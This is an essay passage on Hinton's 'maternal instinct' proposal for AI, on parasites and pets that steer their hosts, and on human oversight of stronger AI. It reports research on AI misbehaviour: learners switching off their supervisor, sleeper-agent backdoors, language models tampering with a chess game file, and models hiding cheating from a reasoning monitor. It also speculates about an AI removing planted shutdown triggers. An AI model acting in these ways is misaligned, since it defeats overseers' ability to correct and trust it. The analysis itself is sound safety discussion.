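LeCun agreed with Hinton more than he usually does. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes a LinkedIn post in which LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". In that design, a system can act only to achieve the goals that people give it, within guardrails that would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks these guardrails would do for a machine what instincts do for an animal.

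LeCun's proposal adds kindness to the unambitious staff member of his earlier argument, and it differs from Hinton's mother more than he suggests. Subservience is control that a designer imposes on a system that may want something else, and it works until the system finds a way around it. A system that cares would not look for a way around, because care is its own motive, but nobody could overrule the system if that motive were slightly wrong. LeCun asks for both guardrails, so he would have to decide which comes first in the hard cases, where they conflict. If a man orders his AI system to help him do something that will ruin his health, for example, a subservient system would obey and a caring one would refuse.

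He also remarked that parental instincts lead people and many other animals to protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This is encouraging for Hinton because it shows that care can extend beyond the relatives it evolved to protect. But it also shows that things that merely resemble the intended object can trigger care, and the same might happen in a system trained to look after people.

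Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who leads the company World Labs and is a friend of Hinton's, objected to his goal. She told CNN at the same conference that his was "the wrong way to frame it", and asked for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". She said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or should choose to, just because a tool is powerful. Li identifies a drawback of Hinton's plan, since babies have very little agency. But she describes AI as a tool, and Hinton disputes that AI systems will remain tools. Preferring to stay in charge doesn't help if he is right that people cannot, though if he is wrong, his plan would have people give up control unnecessarily.

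Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, offered a third view at Ai4. He wants people and AI to form collaborative relationships, which he thinks is smarter than trying to instil human values in AI.

In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, the columnist Marie Boran (2026) argues that Hinton's maternal metaphor is sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural in women, though she accepts that he may not have meant it that way. She cites a Fortune article, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), which paraphrased his plan as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". The phrase is Rogelberg's, not Hinton's, and Hinton has criticised the wish to be the boss of a subservient AI as a "classic male view of the world". Calling the instincts parental would answer part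 of Boran's complaint and better fit the evidence on fathers and adoptive parents.

Boran makes two other objections that would still apply if the idea had a different name. The first is that critics regard maternal instinct as a culturally loaded myth that doesn't match how differently people experience pregnancy and care. Hrdy's evidence partly supports her, because it shows that mothers' care is strong but conditional. An engineer who assumed that mothers love their babies automatically would copy the wrong thing. Boran's second objection is that a few wealthy companies are building AI to suit the people they serve, and that society needs governance and accountability more than it needs AI mothers. Who designs the mother does matter, since a company could build one that cares mostly about its customers.

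### Building the motive in

The more technical objection is that nobody knows how to give a machine such a motive. Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. But control depends less on whether a machine feels anything than on whether it keeps acting as though it cared. Chemistry does not guarantee continued care in people either. A quarter of the mothers in the Paris hospital gave up their babies, though they had the usual hormones.

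Evolution also selected for caring parents over millions of generations, because babies whose parents did not care tended to die and so were less likely to pass on the genes for not caring. Developers cannot select for caring AI systems in the same way, because the failures could destroy civilisation. As of October 2026, researchers had no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put people's safety first, as IBTimes UK noted in its report on Hinton's talk. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that exchange and is an early attempt at the work.

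Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University, argues that an AI system has to be a child before it can be a mother, because something has to teach it to care. In his simulation, a supervisor program raises a learner program and then leaves. At each step, there is a 50% chance that one of a few simulated people gets thirsty and asks for water, and the learner has two steps to bring it. It earns 3 points for doing so, as a kind of thanks. It can also earn points from a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a child's video game. In some versions, the water may be poisoned, and the learner has to replace it first.

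The learner did not develop care on its own. When training depended only on the learner's own points, and those points did not depend on what happened to anyone, Balogh could reverse every label that marked an outcome as harmful without changing how the learner developed. Penalties worked only up to a threshold. With a penalty of 100 points for leaving someone thirsty, the learner still left them thirsty once its own task was worth more than 103 points, which is the penalty plus the points lost by not being thanked. A larger penalty raises the threshold but does not remove it.

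A veto worked better. Balogh trained a separate part of the program to estimate how much harm each action would lead to, including later harm. The veto removes the harmful actions, and the learner chooses the one it rates highest from the rest. If every action does some harm, the learner must choose from the least harmful. No number of points can restore an action that the veto has removed. Learners with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

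Learners that had been taught to serve Anna and Béla by name failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by making the program process everyone in the same way. Bad teaching could also weaken the judgement. If some of its later lessons came from a source that always reported that all was well, it began to let missed requests through when that source had 37.5 percent of the weight in training, and poisonings when it had 50 percent.

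In this simple world, the judgement has to learn only 27 kinds of situation, and somebody has told the program in advance what counts as harm. Balogh did not test whether the learner was more capable than its supervisor, the case that worries Hinton. The successful design is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother. Balogh calls it care, but the learner might still go on with its game if the veto did not stop it. The guarantee holds only while the veto and the rule for updating it stay protected, and a much more capable system might be able to interfere with both.

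### Whether a caring AI would keep its care

Hinton replies that such a system could rewrite its own code but would not want to. He asked Zhao to imagine offering a mother the chance to turn off her maternal instincts, so that a crying baby no longer bothered her. He said most mothers would refuse because they know it would be bad for the baby. In Tenerife he described a mother who would love some sleep but still wouldn't give up the instincts that keep her awake.

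The reasoning is sound, since anyone who chooses between future versions of themselves has to use the values they have now. Steve Omohundro made the same argument about AI systems in general in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and expected them to protect whatever goals they had. If developers got the care slightly wrong, the system would have the same reason to resist their corrections as a perfectly caring system would have to resist corruption. Hinton's argument therefore helps only once developers can install the right motive, and the system's resistance would make a mistake at that stage harder to undo.

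It also requires that care outweigh everything else. Suppose an AI system gives people's welfare a weight of 0.8 and some project of its own a weight of 0.2. It can rewrite itself in a way that lowers people's welfare by 5 points and advances the project by 30. The system loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 and gains 0.2 × 30 = 6, so it goes ahead. Suppose the rewrite also shifts the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The next possible rewrite lowers people's welfare by another 5 points but advances the project by only 16. Under the old weights, the system would have lost 4 and gained 3.2, so it would have refused. Under the new weights, it loses 3.75 and gains 4, so it accepts. The system never decides to stop caring about people. Hinton's requirement that AI should care about people more than about itself would not prevent this, because the system meets that requirement at every step.

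Parents can also lose their care without choosing to. Michael Numan (1974) found that mother rats with damage to a small area at the base of the brain stopped building nests and collecting their pups. Postpartum depression leaves some women feeling little for a baby they had badly wanted. An AI system could likewise lose its care for people through further training, or a mistake in building its successor could leave the successor without that care.

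Balogh has no general result on whether his learner would choose to keep its veto, but he tested a similar question by letting a learner switch off its supervisor during training. The supervisor ended the learner's turn whenever the learner was about to do harm. Balogh calculated that the learner would switch the supervisor off if the reward for helping was less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task. If helping earns 3 points, that happens once the task is worth more than about 3.7. When he set the task reward at 6, all five learners in each group trained this way switched the supervisor off frequently. The mother in Hinton's analogy already loves her baby when someone offers to take that feeling away, whereas a system halfway through training does not yet have the care that would make it want the rest of its training.

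Hinton allows that some AI mothers might not stay loyal. At Ai4 he said that "most of them" would not want to lose their maternal instinct, and he told Zhao that only the other AI mothers could control one that went rogue. Relatives, neighbours and courts can protect human babies from violent parents because those parents are no stronger than they are, and because the adults who wrote the rules were once children. If AI mothers policed one another, people would have no say in which of them counted as rogue.

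## Parasites, crops and pets that steer people and animals

A baby's cry works because natural selection has given parents a motive to answer it. A fungus growing inside an ant is unrelated to it and has no brain, yet it can make the ant leave its nest, climb a plant and bite a leaf at about midday. Such cases are counterexamples even to the narrow form of Hinton's rule, because the gap in intelligence is indisputably large. Writers have made the same argument about wheat, cats and genes.

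### The fungus and the ant

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect tropical ants. A spore sticks to a foraging ant, grows through its shell and spreads inside its body over several weeks. To reproduce, the fungus has to kill the ant, grow a stalk out of the back of its head and shoot spores from the stalk. This would fail in the nest, because ants quickly remove their dead.

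*Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes how a fungus changes the behaviour of ants in a Thai rainforest. The ants nest about 20 metres up in the trees, and healthy ones come down only on trails, to get from one treetop to another. Infected ants wander alone near the ground. Convulsions throw them off plants, and they climb back up only onto low saplings. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the falls keep the ants from getting home. Around noon, the infected ant bites into the main vein on the underside of a leaf about 25 centimetres above the soil, where conditions suit the fungus. By then fungal cells fill its head and its jaw muscles have wasted, so it can't let go. It dies within hours, and the fungus starts to grow out of its body two or three days later.

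The researchers timed 16 bites, all close to noon. On 27 of the 29 leaves they examined, the ant's jaws had cut the main vein. For comparison, they took 13 healthy ants off a trail and put them on the ground. A spider ate one, and the other 12 went back up a tree, typically within half an hour.

Researchers only partly understand how the fungus does this. Its cells surround the ant's brain, but according to the review *Mechanisms behind the Madness*, they do not enter nervous tissue until the ant is dead, so the fungus probably acts through chemicals. The genetics are clearer for a virus that infects caterpillars. *Gene expression during zombie ant biting behavior* describes two viral genes, one that makes the caterpillar more active and one that disturbs its daily climb. The caterpillar dies high on the plant, liquefies, and drips virus onto leaves that other caterpillars eat.

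Hughes and colleagues write that some parasites "completely control" their hosts. The infected ant cannot refuse, so this case is as close to control as any of these. But the fungus is still only steering the ant, because it can produce just one sequence of behaviour, once, ending in the ant's death. It could not make the ant fetch food or attack another colony.

### Toxoplasma in rodents, wolves and people

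*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. Infected cats shed the parasite in their droppings, and rats and mice swallow it with food or water. It then spreads from the rodent's gut and forms cysts in the brain and muscles that can last for life. If a cat eats the rodent, the parasite can reproduce sexually again.

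Rats that have never met a cat normally avoid the smell of one. Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald (2000), in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, let rats roam pens whose corners smelled of the rat itself, water, rabbit or cat. Uninfected rats avoided the cat corner, but infected rats did not, and some even preferred it.

Ajai Vyas and colleagues have found that the parasite may act through the rat's hormones. Infection raises testosterone in male rats and increases the activity of a gene in the medial amygdala, a part of the brain that processes the smells of both predators and mates. The smell of a cat then sets off some of the brain activity that the smell of a female would. Another explanation is inflammation. Madlaina Boillat and colleagues (2020) found that infected mice became bolder in general, not just towards cats, and that the boldest had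 the most cysts. Wendy Ingram and colleagues (2013) infected mice with a weakened strain and found that they still did not avoid cat urine four months later, when the researchers could detect no parasite in their brains. If that is right, the parasite changes the mouse early on and does not have to remain there to direct it.

It is less certain that the change helps the parasite. Amanda Worth, Alan Lymbery and Andrew Thompson (2013) pointed out that nobody had shown that cats in the wild catch more infected rodents than healthy ones. There is some evidence of this kind from larger animals. A study in Kenya found that infected hyena cubs were bolder and that lions were more likely to kill infected hyenas.

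The best-known study of a wild host, *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore* (Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022), used 26 years of records on wolves in Yellowstone National Park and blood tests from 229 of them. About 27 percent of the tests were positive, and wolves whose territory overlapped more with that of cougars, the local cat, were more likely to be infected. Meyer and colleagues estimated that infected wolves had 11 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader, compared with uninfected wolves.

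Newspapers favoured the second figure, but it is very imprecise. As an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no effect, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 2,100. The interval for leaving the pack runs from 1.3 to about 100. The comparison is also problematic because Meyer and colleagues used observations of infected wolves from the blood test until death, but of uninfected wolves from the age of six months until the test. Well over half the samples came from pups and yearlings, so the records of many uninfected wolves covered little or no adult life. The models adjusted for how long each wolf was watched but not for its age at the time. Because adults are the ones who lead packs, some of the effect may be due to age.

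Infection was not clearly linked to whether wolves approached people or cars, or to how they died. The cause of death matters because the parasite benefits from a bold wolf only if a cougar eats it. The review *Toxoplasma gondii in Wild Cervids and Wild Canids* warns against treating the Yellowstone result as proof that the parasite manipulates wild dogs and wolves in general.

The findings in people are mixed. Jaroslav Flegr and colleagues (2002) compared 146 people in Prague who had been in traffic accidents with 446 other residents, and found that the odds of an accident were 2.65 times as high for people infected with Toxoplasma gondii. Stefanie Johnson and colleagues (2018) reported that infected students in the United States were 1.4 times as likely as others to be studying business, which they interpreted as a sign of greater willingness to take risks. But in both studies, infected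 and uninfected people may also have differed in other ways, such as where they grew up.

A more careful test came from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed about a thousand people since their birth in 1972 and 1973. Karen Sugden and colleagues (2016) tested 837 of them for the parasite at age 38, and 28 percent had antibodies. The infected people differed little from the others in mental illness, impulse control, personality or mental ability. They had attempted suicide slightly more often, but chance could explain the difference. Cats very rarely eat people, so there has been little natural selection for effects on human brains. Any effects the parasite does have there are probably side effects of how it acts on rodents.

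### Wheat

In *Sapiens* (English edition 2014), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that wheat domesticated people. He points out that "domesticate" comes from the Latin for house, and that people are the ones who moved into houses. Ten thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass in a small part of the Middle East, and it now covers about 2.25 million square kilometres. Over the same period people gave up hunting and gathering to clear stones, carry water, pull weeds and guard fields, and for most of them the new life was harder and the diet worse.

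He also explains why they did not go back. Each step, such as hoeing a little deeper, looked like an improvement. The extra food let people have more children, and those children ate the surplus. After a few generations nobody remembered another way of living, and there were too many people to feed by hunting.

The journalist Michael Pollan made a similar case in *The Botany of Desire* (2001), using apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes. A bee that visits a flower for nectar also moves the flower's pollen without knowing it. Pollan suggests that gardeners are in the bee's position, since plants that happened to satisfy a human desire for sweetness, beauty or intoxication got people to spread them around the world.

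Pollan knows that a potato plans nothing, and both writers are describing results. Their account is fair as a description of who has multiplied, but much weaker as a claim about who is in charge, because people can change the plant. Wild wheat scatters its seeds when they ripen, but domesticated wheat holds them until somebody threshes it, so it can no longer spread well without farmers. In the 1950s Norman Borlaug and other plant breeders crossed wheat with a short Japanese variety, because tall wheat falls over when heavily fertilised. Short wheat would lose the competition for light in a wild meadow, but people wanted it, and it now fills most wheat fields.

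People also abandon crops. Farmers in eastern North America domesticated marsh elder, a relative of the sunflower, more than 4,000 years ago for its oily seeds. After they took up maize, they stopped growing marsh elder, and the domesticated form died out. American farmers planted about 88 million acres of wheat in 1981 and roughly half as many in 2025, mostly because other crops paid better.

No society can drop all its cereals at once. Wheat, rice and maize provide about half the calories that people eat, so Harari is right that there is no way back. But people can depend on something that has no power over them. Someone who needs a daily pill still makes their own decisions. If wheat failed, people would try to breed a better variety or plant something else, and the wheat could not stop them.

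### Cats

Cats influence people more as infants do. Karen McComb, an animal communication researcher, noticed that her cat woke her with an insistent purr. She and her colleagues recorded ten cats purring when they were seeking food and when they were not, then played the recordings to 50 people at the same volume (*The cry embedded within the purr*, 2009). The listeners judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat could hear the difference.

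The urgent purrs contain a higher sound, at about 380 hertz on average, on top of the usual low rumble. A baby's cry is in much the same range. When the researchers removed this sound from the recordings, listeners found the purrs less urgent. McComb thinks cats learn to exaggerate the sound when it gets them fed, mostly in homes where one person lives alone with the cat.

A cat can get a person out of bed by sounding a little like a baby, whether or not the person knows it. But the same person usually decides what the cat eats, whether it may go out, and whether a vet sterilises it. A cat's influence over its owner also doesn't help cats without owners. Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, but the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity, estimates that American animal shelters killed roughly 270,000 cats that year.

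### Genes

In a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, Brian Moore answered Hinton's remark about precedents by saying that people are very intelligent but "extremely controlled by very stupid things", including their DNA. He found this encouraging because it suggests that simple rules can limit a complex system, but he added that an AI system would have to be unable to change those rules.

Genes build the brain and supply its basic wants, so in one sense they set people's aims, which no parasite or pet can do. But they cannot change those aims afterwards. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins compares genes to the programmer of a chess computer, who must put in all the advice beforehand and may not touch the machine during the game. Genes that made people enjoy sex used to be enough to produce children, but contraception let people keep the pleasure and have fewer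 babies. South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average. Any genetic correction can come only through later generations, which will be smaller.

Natural selection "trained" people to leave many descendants by giving them desires that led to this in the conditions of the time. Once people were clever enough to change those conditions, they kept following the desires even when doing so no longer led to many descendants. This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who hopes to put simple rules into an AI system.

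### How steering evolves

The fungus's effect on the ant evolved without anyone designing it. Some fungi happened to release something that changed where their ants died. Those fungi left more spores, and the process repeated over an enormous number of infections. Fossil leaves 48 million years old carry the same bite marks, according to *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus*.

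Ants evolve too, but they have not escaped the fungus. Dawkins and John Krebs gave the general explanation in 1979: the fox is running for its dinner and the rabbit for its life, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Here, the fungus is the one whose life is at stake. As an invented example, if a colony loses 2 percent of its workers to the fungus, a mutation that made the ants fully resistant would save the colony that 2 percent. A mutation in the fungus that raised the share of infected ants dying in a place that suits it from 40 to 60 percent would give it 50 percent more offspring. If resistance also made healthy ants 3 percent worse at finding food, selection would work against resistance.

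A parasite or pet usually exploits a trait the host needs. People could ignore a cat's purr more easily if they cared less about crying babies, but then their babies would suffer. The need for the trait keeps the stronger party under the weaker one's influence. Unlike an official's pay or an army's habit of obedience, this involves no agreement, and the host doesn't have to know about it.

Selection of this kind produces effects that fit particular hosts. Charissa de Bekker and colleagues (2014) found that one *Ophiocordyceps* fungus could kill several species of ant in the laboratory but changed the behaviour only of those it infects in nature. Other members of the group can manipulate a wider range of ants. *Evaluating the tradeoffs* found the death grip in ants of several genera, though the height of the bite and the growth of the fungus varied with the host. In either case, a parasite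 can overcome a new defence only if a useful mutation arises. That can be enough when the parasite's generations are short and the host is slow to respond, as malaria's resistance to one drug after another shows, but it works badly against a host that can find out how the parasite manipulates it.

### The Guinea worm

The Guinea worm has infected people for thousands of years. Its larvae live in tiny water fleas, which people swallow when they drink from a pond. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a blister, often on the leg or foot. The blister burns, and many people put the leg in water to cool it. The worm then releases its larvae into the water, where fleas eat them, and the cycle repeats when someone drinks the water. As with the ant, the parasite needs its host to go to a particular place, and the burning leads the host there.

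People could see the Guinea worm, and healers have long drawn it out by winding it slowly round a stick, but they did not know how it got in. In 1870 the Russian naturalist Alexei Fedchenko found the larvae in water fleas. After that, it was clear in principle that keeping people with blisters out of the water, and the fleas out of drinking water, would prevent infection. An organised campaign to do this everywhere began only in the 1980s. Former US president Jimmy Carter's charity, the Carter Center, has led it since 1986.

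There is still no vaccine or medicine. Villagers strain their water through cloth. Health workers treat ponds with a chemical that kills the fleas, and keep infected people away from water until the worm is out. Anyone who reports a case gets a reward, often $100 or more, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*. The numbers of human cases worldwide are:

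| Year | Human cases |
|---|---|
| 1986 | about 3.5 million (estimate) |
| 2011 | 1,058 |
| 2013 | 148 |
| 2015 | 22 |
| 2019 | 54 |
| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 14 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 10 (provisional) |

The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports one more case by late May 2026, a 29-year-old man in Ethiopia who often drank from forest ponds while gathering wood.

The burning still drives infected people into water, though few people now get the disease. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* that health workers contained only three of the 15 cases in 2024, and in 2025 they contained only four of the 10. The standard is strict, since one step into a pond is enough to fail it. Still, the figures show that people beat back the worm while the urge remained. They broke its cycle at other points, mainly with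 cloth filters and larvicide.

The worm survives mostly in animals. Since 2012 it has spread among dogs, which drink from ponds, eat raw fish scraps and can't be taught to filter their water. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) gives figures for animal infections in 2025 that add up to 683, slightly more than the 664 in 2024. Of the 2025 infections, 445 were in Cameroon. In response, people tie up dogs during the season when the worm spreads. Cameroon found 88 infected animals in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025.

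Progress can also reverse. In the Chadian province of Moyen-Chari, Guinea worm infections in animals fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, then rose to 32 in 2026, according to Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026). WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) says that the work has taken longer than anyone expected and that the target "still feels some distance away". War and poverty explain some of the delay. Even so, human cases fell by more than 99.99 percent within 40 years, once people understood how the worm had exploited them since antiquity and acted together. The worm's only response was to keep infecting the animals it could still reach.

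### Whether people could steer AI in the same way

The parasites, crops and pets in these cases developed ways to exploit weaknesses in animals and people over a very long time, though cats learn some of how to do this within their own lives. People have no such history with AI, but they can search a copy of a system for weaknesses millions of times in a few days, which could replace that history.

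Weaker players can already exploit some AI systems that are better than people at one task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by luring it into a kind of position that it misjudges. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested several defenses for Go programs. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defense.

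Developers could also plant a weakness. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The standard methods for training out bad behaviour did not remove this habit. The experiment was meant as a warning about hidden bad behaviour, but a developer could in principle use the same method to make a system stop working whenever it meets a certain phrase.

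A trigger like that would be a useful extra safeguard, but it has the same limits as the other cases here. It would have only one effect, and anyone who learned the phrase could use it, including a thief or a rival AI system. The developers would have tested it on systems that were not trying to remove it. KataGo has no information about its weakness and cannot study its own games between matches. A superhuman AI that can read research papers would learn that developers plant triggers, and it could search copies of itself for them, keep the relevant inputs from reaching it, or build a successor without them. People needed more than a century after Fedchenko to organise against the Guinea worm, partly because millions of villagers had to change their habits. A single system, or many copies of one, would not have that difficulty.

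Cats can still steer people who understand how they do it. Most people who read McComb's study presumably kept feeding their cats, because they like them and feeding them is little trouble. An AI system might likewise find the trigger that people use to stop it and leave the trigger in place. But it would do so only if it did not mind being stopped, and such a system would probably stop when asked.

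## People supervising AI systems that outperform them

People already use chess programs that beat them easily and never resist when switched off. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and for about twenty years no human has had a realistic chance against the best programs. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the score each can expect against the other. Magnus Carlsen's best rating, the human record, was 2882, and the free program Stockfish is rated about 3600 on lists of games between programs. The two scales don't match exactly, because people and programs seldom meet in serious games, but with a gap of 700 points Carlsen could expect fewer than 2 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point.

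People control Stockfish completely by the test of dismissal. They choose the position and the time limit, and they can close the program even when it is winning. This would be a counterexample even to the narrow form of Hinton's rule if skill at chess were the same as capability, but capability covers many tasks and Stockfish only plays chess. It searches only through legal moves, none of which can stop a person from closing the program. It also has no information about the person or the computer, so its search can't produce a plan to keep itself running.

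A much weaker chess player can have options that a stronger one lacks. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told language models to win against Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of the models, including DeepSeek's R1, tampered with the game without any hint that they could, for example by trying to rewrite the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Stockfish was by far the better player, but it had no way to consider such an action or respond to it. The language models were like the manager who finds an option that the owner did not know about.

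### Power rather than intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess gives people the wrong idea about AI in general. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades and remained tools.

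Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should measure power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They also argue that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

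Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which AI systems could escape control. Growing capability gives them power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that all-powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but want to stop capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe.

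Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" for skill at tasks, and put money, access and authority under "power". If all of these count towards capability, as they do in line 2 of the argument, then they propose to keep AI systems very skilled but weak overall. Weber's officials were in much the same position, since a chief economist may understand the budget better than the president but cannot sign it. Shibu reported that LeCun expects superintelligent AI systems to remain subordinate because designers will give them no other aim. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on limiting what the systems can access.

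Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for supervising AI systems mostly come from older kinds of engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires. A bookkeeping program, for example, might read invoices and prepare payments without holding the password to the bank account. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit, audits check it before and during use, and designers can make its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person either to start approving actions without checking them or to lose out to a less careful competitor. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem. Developers have an advantage here because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of lying.

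The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to improve itself to far beyond human level within about ten years, replies in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It mocks the claim about scales of intelligence by applying it to size. Whether a long thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether one goes by length or weight, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, the paper argues, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

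The jumbo jet example is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It is a weaker answer to the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee power, because a prisoner can be much cleverer than the guards and still be in prison. Critics must therefore show that AI systems can use their skill to gain power, or that people will give it to them. The AI Futures Project mainly argues that people will give it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts are slow to adopt complicated AI, and the AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. A rule that AI systems should have the least access they need works only if somebody can enforce it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) supports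 many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies but argues that they are deeply wrong to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined several of their critics in a statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, which said that making AI systems reliably pursue the right aims is an unsolved problem, and that people should not let AI systems make important decisions or run critical systems. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets one of Narayanan's interviews as predicting that AI would take most decisions out of the hands of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook, though its author worried about having misunderstood him. That prediction would be hard to reconcile with the statement's second point, because a chief executive who signs whatever the system recommends would hold the authority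 that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep in name only, as many boy kings did.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, among other tools, having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. Researchers have been testing whether a weaker party can oversee a stronger one, usually with a weak AI model in place of the human.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the test that started much of this work, though the test is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers wanted to know whether a strong model would learn anything from a teacher that makes more mistakes than it does. They trained a weak model on a task with correct answers, had it label new examples, some wrongly, and trained a strong model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the strong model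 on correct answers to see how well it could have done. They measured success by how much of the gap between the weak model and this best case the student closed. With invented figures, if the teacher gets 60 percent right, the student 72 percent, and the student with perfect teaching 80 percent, the student has closed 12 of the 20 points, or 60 percent of the gap.

The students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues used a teacher about as able as GPT-2, a model from 2019, to train GPT-4. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the teacher, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, the task closest to what companies do. There the student closed only about a tenth of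 the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could achieve if trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, it closed hardly any of that gap when the teacher was much weaker.

The good results are less reassuring about control than they seem. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher by disregarding the teacher's mistakes, which it could do because it had already learned the task that the teacher's labels were meant to teach. Such a student is useful, but the teacher can't tell whether the student disagrees because it knows better or because it has a different goal. Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup may have been too easy, because future systems might become very good at copying human errors and because GPT-4 had probably learned a lot about these tasks from human writing.

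A supervisor may do better if it can see the stronger system's reasoning, which some language models write out before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model on programming tasks, where the model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught about 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the stronger model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

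So a weaker supervisor could follow a stronger system fairly well, as long as nobody used the supervisor's findings to train the system. But a company that catches its model planning to cheat will be strongly tempted to use that finding in training.

### Debate and the size of the gap

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally strong AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The method does not depend on an AI system revealing its reasoning. The judge doesn't need to be able to find the flaw in a false argument, because the opponent can point it out and has an incentive to do so. In that respect, debate resembles the fire alarms that let legislators supervise agencies they don't understand. The method depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

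Early results were good. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the debating models could read. People answered 88 percent correctly after a debate and 60 percent without one. In a 2025 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. Participants, some with mainstream views and some sceptical, judged factual claims about it. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10 percent more accurate than those who talked to a single AI adviser. Debate helped the sceptics too, though less than the others.

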